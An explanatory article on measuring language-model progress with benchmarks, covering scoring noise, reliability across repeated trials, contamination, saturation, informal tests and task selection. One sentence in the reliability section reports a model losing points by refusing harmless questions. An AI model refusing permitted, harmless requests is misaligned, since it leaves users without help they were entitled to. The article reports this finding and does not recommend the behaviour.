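# How to measure the progress of language models with benchmarks

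## What a benchmark measures and what counts as progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers give to many language models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in text, and often images, and produce text. Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, and much of the argument over how fast the field is moving is about these tables. Testers need benchmarks because they cannot observe a capability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts mathematical reasoning with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Testers have to infer mathematical reasoning from answers to problems that seem to require it.

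Inferring a model's ability from its benchmark score relies on several choices in the benchmark's design. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark. GSM8K was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems to do so, and counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the correct one. Any of these choices can go wrong. For example, a benchmark that takes its problems from an exam without calculators inherits numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large, awkward numbers. The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only a little over half came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed.

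### From prompt to score

The smallest unit of measurement is a trial, one run of one model on one task. The tester sends the model a prompt, the text that sets out the task. The model produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Early draws affect later ones, so two trials with the same prompt can produce different answers, one right and one wrong. A grading rule then marks each answer. The success rate is the share of trials that succeed, on one task or averaged over a whole benchmark.

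A short coding task gives a simple example of the cycle. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python programming problems. One of them asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list of whole numbers. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. The model writes the function, and a program runs it on inputs whose correct outputs the testers know. These checks are called unit tests, and HumanEval has about eight per problem. The trial succeeds if the function passes them all, regardless of how the code looks. This problem can be solved in one line of code, but Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, had only a 17% chance of passing in a single trial. Its chance was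 90% on an easier problem and 0.5% on a harder one.

Agent tasks are longer. An agent is a model that works in steps, issuing a command, receiving the result and continuing from there. It needs a harness, the software that gives a model its prompt, tools, memory and limits during a trial. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built from reported problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames accepted names that ended in an invisible line break. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix. The human programmer changed only two lines, but the codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, and much of the work is finding the right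 place to make the change.

A program grades the result by running tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must now pass, while the rest passed before and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. In the experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, which did not yet use agents, a search program selected files that looked relevant and the model wrote its change in one go. The best model of 2023 solved 1.96% of the tasks.

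Reasoning tasks with a numerical answer are the easiest to grade. A common source is the AIME, an American high-school competition that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes as two sets of 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. An invented question in the same format, easier than most real ones, is "What are the last three digits of 7 to the power 2,026?" The answer is 649, because the last three digits of the powers of 7 repeat every 20 steps. *MathArena* (2025) prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, where a program can find it. The program ignores the reasoning, so a model that reaches 649 by a faulty argument gets full credit, though a blind guess would be right only one time in a thousand.

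### Where the error comes from

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. It might have scored differently on 100 other, equally suitable tasks, because it could have found them easier or harder. It might also have scored differently on the same tasks, because its answers vary randomly between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source of error data noise and the second prediction noise. Running more trials on the same tasks reduces only prediction noise, so a tester needs more tasks to reduce data noise.

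Two equal scores can contain quite different mixtures of these errors. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US government's measurement institute, compares two tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. In one, models answer word problems about small tables of data; in the other, they judge whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, the models gave more consistent results when the same question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to the next. On the logic problems, results varied more between repeats and less between questions, so repeated trials would do more to steady that score.

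When testers report a score's uncertainty, they usually give a standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. Many testers report no uncertainty, and Bean and colleagues found that 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Levels, differences and trends

"The model solves 60% of these tasks" is a claim about the model's level of performance. Supporting it requires sound tasks, a sound grader, enough trials, and a statement of what the 60% describes. If it describes these tasks alone, its uncertainty comes only from random variation in the model's answers. The uncertainty is larger if it describes similar tasks in general, because the choice of tasks also affects the result. NIST recommends that testers state which of the two they mean.

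*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of questions that are supposed to be easy for people, shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, and 80.3% of the answers were right. They then dropped questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that proved ambiguous or faulty. On the 136 questions that remained, 90.8% of the same answers were right. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, therefore depends on the selection of tasks as much as any model's score does.

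Two percentages reported for the same benchmark can also measure different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked, rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. According to OpenAI, the best model still solved 80.9% of the tasks in February 2026.

A claim that model B beats model A depends on the difference between their scores, which can be unreliable even when each score seems reasonable on its own. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, the luck of which questions were chosen would typically move each total by about five, so a gap of two is no evidence that B is better. Testing both models on the same tasks helps a good deal. If B scores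 60% on last year's exam and A scores 50% on this year's, B may be ahead only because last year's exam was easier. A comparison can also be valid when the scores themselves are wrong. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, both scores are too low, but B may still be ahead because it is better.

To measure how fast the best models are improving, one needs results from many models over a long period, comparable test conditions, and a scale on which a ten-point gain means much the same early as late. Percentages rarely provide such a scale. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which also draws its tasks from real code repositories, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Someone who followed only one of these benchmarks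 would have reported either a slowdown or rapid progress, depending on which one they followed.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge from 2020, contain errors, and that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Since the benchmark has 500 tasks, this would put the ceiling near 84% for a model working only from the problem descriptions.

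The other persistent threat to a trend is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than skill. For example, when OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of the Django task, the model reproduced the two-line fix exactly.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so a score of 80.3% is hard to interpret. The rise in scores is more reliable, because broken tasks can't account for all of it. Human reviewers, the stricter of two sets of judges, counted 34.1% of the tasks as broken. Even if every one of those tasks had gone from failed to passed, they would account for 34 of the 57 points gained,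 and the other 23 would have to come from tasks the reviewers accepted.

### Best, reliable and default performance

All of these claims also depend on whether the tester requires a model to succeed at least once in several trials or in every trial. The probability that it succeeds at least once in k trials is called pass@k, and the probability that it succeeds in all k is called pass^k. If a model succeeds in 90% of trials on a task and the trials are independent, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is 66%.

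Pass@k is one way to measure what a model can do at its best. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one trial per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher number is useful to someone who can easily check answers, for instance by running tests, and discard the failures, but it is of little use to someone who gets one answer and has to act on it. Another way to find a model's best performance is elicitation, the work of finding the prompt, harness and budget under which it shows what it can do. A low score after poor elicitation is weak evidence of the model's limits.

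Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Researchers at Princeton, who evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, argue that accuracy is necessary but not enough. Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure reliability, with 136 families of four closely related tasks, such as counting objects in slightly different pictures. They ran six trials per task and calculated how often a model would succeed in at least one of 16 trials spread evenly over a family, and how often it would succeed in all 16.

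| Model (developer), at its highest tested effort | One trial | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

These models score almost the same in the middle column. In the last column, Claude Opus 5.5 is 29 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, although the gap on a single trial is under seven points. Opus lost 4.4 points there by refusing harmless questions. Averaged over the 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed in all six trials, so not all of the unreliability is bad luck. The other half came from tasks that the model sometimes solved. All the figures are probably lower than they would be on a random selection of easy questions,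 because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their calibration models had got wrong.

Benchmark scores can also differ from what users get by default. Many models have an effort setting, which governs how much reasoning they produce before they answer. Turning it down from high to low reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's figure for all 16 trials from 80.5% to 63.1%. Most people also do not use benchmarks to choose their model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the available models and thinking levels depend on a user's plan, and that GPT-5.6 Luna is becoming the default on the Free and Go plans. Luna is the smallest model of its family, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* complained that free users no longer get any of the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still a step up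 from the previous free default. Both can be right, because the default can improve with every release and still be a poor guide to the best model available on the same day. GPT-6 Luna, a later small model, trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 23 points on a single trial in the table above, even with Luna's effort setting at its highest.

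## What a single informal attempt can and cannot show

Most people judge a language model by asking it a question or two and deciding from the answers whether it can do that sort of thing. They have no fixed set of tasks and usually no plan for how many attempts to make.

If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. About a third of the people who tried the model three times would therefore conclude that it could not do the task at all.

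A run of failures can also be used to estimate how high the true success rate might be. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in n tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Tries, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this run if the true rate is 10% |
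|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

One failure rules out almost nothing, and even a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could fail ten times in a row. By the same formula, a model that has succeeded ten times out of ten could still fail up to 26% of the time. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the tester decided in advance how many to make. They apply only to the question the tester asked, in its exact wording.

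Demonstrations often break the assumption that the attempt to be reported was chosen in advance. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a user who posts only that success is still posting a genuine transcript. A model with a 50% success rate will almost always succeed at least once in ten tries, so it is five times as reliable but only about one and a half times as likely to give its user a success to post. A viewer who doesn't know how many tries there were can therefore learn very little about reliability from the result.

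If a model writes a working program for a new specification, it can write that program at least some of the time under the conditions of the attempt. A failure doesn't show that the model can't, because the cause might be the wording of the prompt, the settings, chance, or the use of an older or smaller model than the user had in mind. A success can also mislead. The model may have guessed, which works half the time on a question with two possible answers, the user may have given hints, or the answer may have been in the model's training data.

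### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

An early dispute about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, concerned this difference. OpenAI had trained it only to continue a piece of text, so users got answers from it by writing the beginning of a question-and-answer transcript. Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) used the beginning OpenAI suggested, which contained five sensible questions with correct answers. GPT-3 then did well on trivia and many common-sense questions, but badly on nonsense questions. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered one, and when asked how to sporgle a morgle, it answered that you use a sporgle.

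Lacker concluded that GPT-3 did not know how to object to a question or admit ignorance, but warned that other prompts could change its behaviour drastically. The post linked to demonstrations by others, including the writer Gwern Branwen, who had got GPT-3 to express uncertainty and to keep track of a sequence of operations. Branwen replied to critics that sampling from a model can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence, because another prompt might bring the knowledge out. Lacker's opening prompt contained no nonsense questions and no example of anyone declining to answer, so a confident reply to every question was a reasonable way to continue the transcript.

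Nick Cammarata of OpenAI tried a different opening. He wrote that the AI in the transcript answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he gave two examples. Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports a small test of a longer version of this prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. This is good evidence that it could to some extent tell them apart, though the second figure is slightly generous. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the question as a success when GPT-3 then accepted it. GPT-3 also rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?", apparently because one of the nonsense examples was about where rocks learn to play piano.

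The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He allowed it a third reply, "I don't know", and published every question asked with that prompt. When asked whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd but meaningful question, GPT-3 replied that the question was nonsense. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was not reliable.

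Branwen was right that Lacker's transcript could not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense. But we could excuse any failure this way, since there is always another prompt to try. Sabeti and Davis made the dispute easier to settle by fixing a prompt and counting the results. Both could then partly answer how often GPT-3 recognised nonsense, and in which questions.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

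In the summer of 2024 people noticed that leading chatbots could not count the r's in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collected some of the exchanges and press coverage. In one exchange, ChatGPT answered two. When the user spelled the word out to show that there were three, it congratulated the user on a clever trick and repeated its answer. The usual explanation was that models receive text as tokens, which are common fragments of text, rather than letter by letter. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, received "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry".

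The failure was easy to reproduce, but it showed little about how well the models counted letters. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) drew 500 random English words and asked models how often a given letter occurred in each. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the eight other models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. When Xu and Ma told GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy came close to 100%.

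Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, set a harder task. They tested models on 10,000 words and marked a word wrong if the model miscounted any of its letters. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the other models got more than half wrong. The prompt also told the models to reply directly with the counts, so they could not use the reasoning that had helped in Xu and Ma's experiment. Errors rose steeply when a letter appeared more than once, and most models could not handle words in which a letter appeared more than twice. "Strawberry" has three r's, so the best-known example made letter counting look harder for these models than it was on most words.

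Later, correct answers about the same word became misleading too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, got it right in late 2024, though it took around 22 seconds according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). By November 2025, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answered the original question correctly but still made mistakes on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question, in which case a correct answer no longer shows that a model can count letters. Yet Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still found two r's. Both reports may well be accurate, since neither includes enough attempts to estimate a success rate.

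A model can handle letters well in one task and badly in another. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models in *SyntaxBench*, all much smaller than the leading ones. On four simple tasks, such as finding the length of a string and spotting palindromes, most results for the larger of these models reached 90%. But when the models had to extract the text between two numbered positions in a long document, the best scored 6.75%. Someone who tried only one of these tasks could have concluded that the models were good or bad at handling letters, depending on the task.

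### The Erdős announcement

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades and made partial progress on 11 more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted it. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers.

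GPT-5 had done something useful, since finding a forgotten proof in a large literature is hard. The mistake was crediting it with proving the results when it had found existing proofs. Repeating the attempt would not have exposed this mistake, because GPT-5 might have found the same papers every time. To catch it, somebody had to know or check where the solutions came from.

A false report that a model has proved something is no evidence that models can't prove such things, so some readers drew too much from the correction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking less clear. Within about a year, models had proved much more than Weil had announced. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems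 in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That month Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version.

### Developers who felt faster

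Long experience with a tool can mislead people too, because it rarely includes a comparison. A programmer who finishes a job with AI in three hours has to guess how long it would have taken without AI.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared work done with and without AI in a randomized trial in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. In a follow-up, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had thought that AI was speeding them up, as *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out, so these experts were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

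The trial measured the tools of early 2025, and METR began a second one that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable for other reasons too. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse.

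The missing developers and tasks were probably those that AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models speed developers up materially. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown as a finding about current tools, or to cite the 18% as a measured gain, as some posts did. The first trial still shows that people can use a tool every day and be wrong about whether it saves them time. METR makes the same point about developers who now report very large speed-ups.

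### Which attempts become public

The attempts that most people hear about have also been selected. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion from the early days of GPT-3, describes how this happened with no intent to deceive. Users would undo a dull reply and ask for another, trim the end off a rambling one, and keep going until they had something good. They shared only the interesting transcripts, and readers passed on the most interesting of those. A commenter replied that critics were even keener to share bad samples, and that writers kept linking to Lacker's post, for example, as proof of GPT-3's stupidity.

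Even authentic posts can make a model look far less accurate than it is. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model a question that it answers correctly 99% of the time. About 100 will get a wrong answer and 9,900 a right one. If one in ten of those who got a wrong answer post it, and one in a thousand of those who got a right answer do, the public will see about ten failures and ten successes, which suggests an accuracy of 50%.

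People share the results they find remarkable, which can make a model look better or worse than it is. They share successes on tasks that seem beyond machines and failures on tasks that any child could do. As models improve, mistakes on easy questions become rarer but also more entertaining, so embarrassing screenshots can keep appearing even while the error rate falls. Impressive demonstrations can also keep appearing while the ordinary user's results stay the same.

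### What informal testing is good for

Informal attempts still find things that benchmarks miss, because a benchmark contains only the tasks its makers thought of, while a person experimenting with a chatbot can try anything. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research as typically starting with simple, intuitive tests that reveal a glaring failure, which then motivate larger and more systematic tests. Research on letter counting followed this course. Anecdotes suggested that tokenization caused the errors, but researchers who tested the idea have not reached agreement. Xu and Ma found that giving models the letters one by one did not help, while Larni and colleagues found that models made more errors on words that occupied more tokens, and attribute much of the trouble to tokenization.

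Users also know what they wanted, which a transcript may not reveal. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects people's conversations with chatbots along with their comments, found failures in 45 of 194 conversations. Most of these failures were visible only to someone who read the transcript alongside the user's note. For example, one participant complained that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI". The most common failure was that the model had misunderstood or reframed the request. An answer to a slightly different question can look good to a grader who doesn't know what the user wanted.

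A more recent example began with a post on the social network Mastodon in early 2026. The writer had told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and had asked whether to walk or drive. All four advised walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The post drew a lot of attention, and according to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. Other people began testing it.

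### Turning an anecdote into a small test

The easiest way to improve on a single attempt is to repeat it. Opper, a company that sells access to many models, asked each model once in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* and found that 11 correctly chose to drive. It then asked each model ten more times, and its founder reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that only 5 of the 11 were consistently right. GPT-5 was right 7 times out of 10, so a single attempt could easily have recorded either a pass or a fail. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were wrong all ten times, which by the formula above puts their success rate on that prompt below 26%. Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Most of the models did worse, but the question was not quite as trivial for people as the jokes about it implied.

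Anyone running such a test should record the exact model and version, the date, the full prompt and the settings, including whether the model could search the web. Each try should start in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, should be above zero. At zero, the model will give much the same answer every time, so twenty tries will add little to one.

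The tester should settle the number of tries and the rule for a correct answer before starting, then check the rule on real replies. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) ran the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo's first scoring program searched replies for "walk" and "drive", treated any that contained both as ambiguous, and gave every prompt a score of zero, including the ones that worked. With a better scorer, the bare question still scored 0 out of 20, and the fullest prompt scored 20 out of 20. A tester who wants to know what the model can do should therefore try at least one other reasonable prompt before recording that the model can't do the task.

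Repeating a single question can mislead if the model finds that version unusually hard. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in simple mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values. For one model, a single fraction accounted for 82% of its errors on one problem. Someone who happened to test only that fraction could have repeated the question many times and wrongly concluded that the model was unable to solve that type of problem. Trying ten versions of a question three times each is therefore usually more informative than trying one version thirty times.

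In the car-wash case, the versions might ask about taking a bicycle to the repair shop or a dog to the groomer. Some should have the opposite answer, such as a visit to the car wash to ask about its opening hours, because otherwise a model that always recommends driving would get full marks. GPT-3 made an error of this kind when Sabeti asked it sensible questions about pianos.

The report should give every count and the prompt used for each. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes 100 correct answers out of 100 with one set of instructions as perfect accuracy, but a failure rate of up to 3% would be compatible with that result. With two longer prompts that included the same instructions, the model scored 0 out of 20 and 6 out of 20.

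A test that grew out of a failure also can't show how often a model fails in general, however many tries it includes. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) expanded the idea into 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. They tried candidate questions on a strong model and kept versions that it got wrong. The best of the 12 models they tested avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions. They describe the benchmark as a way to expose weaknesses, not as an estimate of how often such failures occur in everyday use. To estimate that, a tester would need to choose tasks without looking at how the models do on them.

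## Choosing the tasks and keeping them out of training data

Anyone measuring how often models fail at some kind of work, or whether they fail less than last year, must first define that work. For example, a set of tasks can support or undermine the claim that "models are getting better at repairing reported bugs in public Python projects", but "models are getting better at coding" is too vague to test because nobody can say which tasks would count against it.

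Many benchmark makers don't define the ability they want to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. The review covers papers from leading academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

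Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Defining the ability being tested helps because it settles which difficulties belong in the test. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its grade-school word problems to reading comprehension and logic. A model can get the logic right and still make an arithmetic mistake, so the paper lets its own model use a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest building the calculator into the benchmark, or letting models answer with a formula that the grader evaluates. Otherwise, scores will differ just because one tester supplied a calculator and another didn't.

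### From the claim to a set of tasks

The tester next describes the population, which is all the tasks that the claim covers. For the claim about bugs, it might be every bug report that programmers closed with a code change during 2026 in Python projects above a certain size. An actual list is best, because it lets the tester count the tasks that get left out. Some always are, for example because an old project no longer installs or because a project has no tests to grade a repair with.

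Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows how to calculate whether the tasks a benchmark leaves out could change a ranking. If a benchmark leaves out a share W of the population, the difference between two models on the whole population is (1 − W) times their difference on the tasks kept, plus W times their difference on the tasks left out. Suppose model B leads model A by 4 points on a benchmark that leaves out 40% of the population. A is better on the whole population if it leads by more than 6 points on the missing tasks. The benchmark scores can't show whether it does, but a tester can consider whether a lead that large is plausible, or run both models on a small sample of the missing tasks. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks for search, recommendation and similar systems, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came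 from.

The tasks should then be drawn at random from the population. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their tasks, while 27.0% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the scores of about 55 models on different combinations of the eight parts of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and found that six different models could rank first. The choice of tasks can also change the measured rate of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports faster progress since 2023 than METR's earlier estimate, mainly because METR had changed its tasks without a rigid rule for selecting them.

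A purely random sample may consist mostly of tasks that every current model can do. To avoid this, a tester can divide the population into bands of difficulty, draw at random from each, and record each band's share of the population so that the results can be weighted to represent the whole. The bands should be based on human evidence, such as how long a repair took. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the difficulty ratings of programming-contest websites to sort 511 problems into 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard ones. It left out problems that were probably too hard for even the best models of the day. Leaving these out makes differences between current models easier to see, but it also means that models will approach the maximum score sooner. A series meant to run for years needs some tasks that no model can yet do and some that old and small models sometimes manage,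 so that the strongest models score below 100% and the weakest above zero.

People should then try the tasks, to confirm that they can be solved and to find out how hard they are. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for GSM1k, a new set of problems written to match GSM8K. A second person solved each of 2,108 draft problems without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. An audit cut these to 1,375, and the team then dropped more to match the size of GSM8K's answers, leaving 1,205. Throwing out every mismatch also removes sound problems that the second person got wrong, which are likely to be the harder ones, so the team checked difficulty separately. Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved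 an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from the new set. Such checks take little time for school arithmetic but a lot for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its set.

The tester should also decide what would disqualify a task before seeing any model's score. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, ran the official solution to each of 70 coding problems against the problem's own tests. It discarded only the 12 problems whose official solution failed, so no model's performance affected the selection. Every benchmark has faulty tasks, so a tester who looks for faults only where a favoured model has failed will find some. Removing them raises that model's score, while equally faulty tasks that it passed stay in.

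### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

Building a benchmark out of questions that a leading model gets wrong leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it understates that model's ability and can exaggerate later progress. Suppose model A has an even chance of passing each of 200 tasks. It fails about 100 of them, and the tester keeps those as the benchmark, so A's recorded score is zero. Model B, which is equally good, scores about 50%. A would also score about 50% if the tester ran it again, so its next version could seem to gain 50 points without being any better. Real failures are only partly due to chance, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it has the same direction.

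*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes an experiment with earlier language models in which filtering test questions against one model made them harder for every model, but also changed the models' ranking. The filtered set could be unfairly hard for a model built on the same base as the one used for filtering. Some of the change in ranking may have been due to chance, because the scores had also moved closer to what guessing would achieve.

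Some benchmark makers let a panel of models vote instead. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the knowledge test MMLU, left out questions that more than four of eight models had answered correctly. Li shows that a panel reduces the bias but can't remove it. One model's vote decides whether a question stays only when the other votes are balanced at the threshold. In that case a wrong answer keeps the question and a right answer removes it, so voting can never raise the model's score. Using stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of coding tasks, Li found that a voting model lost 4.07 points when eight models voted and 0.39 points when 96 did. With eight voters, scoring the models on their answers to a different version of the prompts, one not used in the vote, cut the loss to 1.24 points.

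The vote also slightly lowers the scores of models related to the voters. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other members of that family lost about 0.66 points. Four of the eight models that voted on MMLU-Pro's questions were from the Llama 2 line. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, and in all 36 the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after the vote, so the vote may not explain all of these reversals. Among models that scored clearly above guessing and were not descended from the voters, order changes were no more common than on random sets of questions.

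Filtering tasks by the votes of a large and varied panel of models is tolerable for comparing unrelated models, but riskier for measuring a trend, because one developer's successive models are often related. Li recommends that benchmark makers name the panel's members and their model families, state the voting rule, keep each model's answers to each question, and report the voters' scores separately. A tester can also run every model on a random sample of the unfiltered tasks, which costs more but directly shows how much the filter has changed the comparison.

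### The old recipe for reasoning tasks

Careful sampling does not help much if models can already do nearly all the tasks in the population. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that this has happened to the usual kind of benchmark, which asked text-only questions with easily graded answers that experts could work out within several hours and models could not. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was of this kind and lasted unusually well, but it is now saturated, as are many similar benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of the four properties (text only, short, easy to grade, and experts ahead of models) and accepting that the new benchmark will take more time and money.

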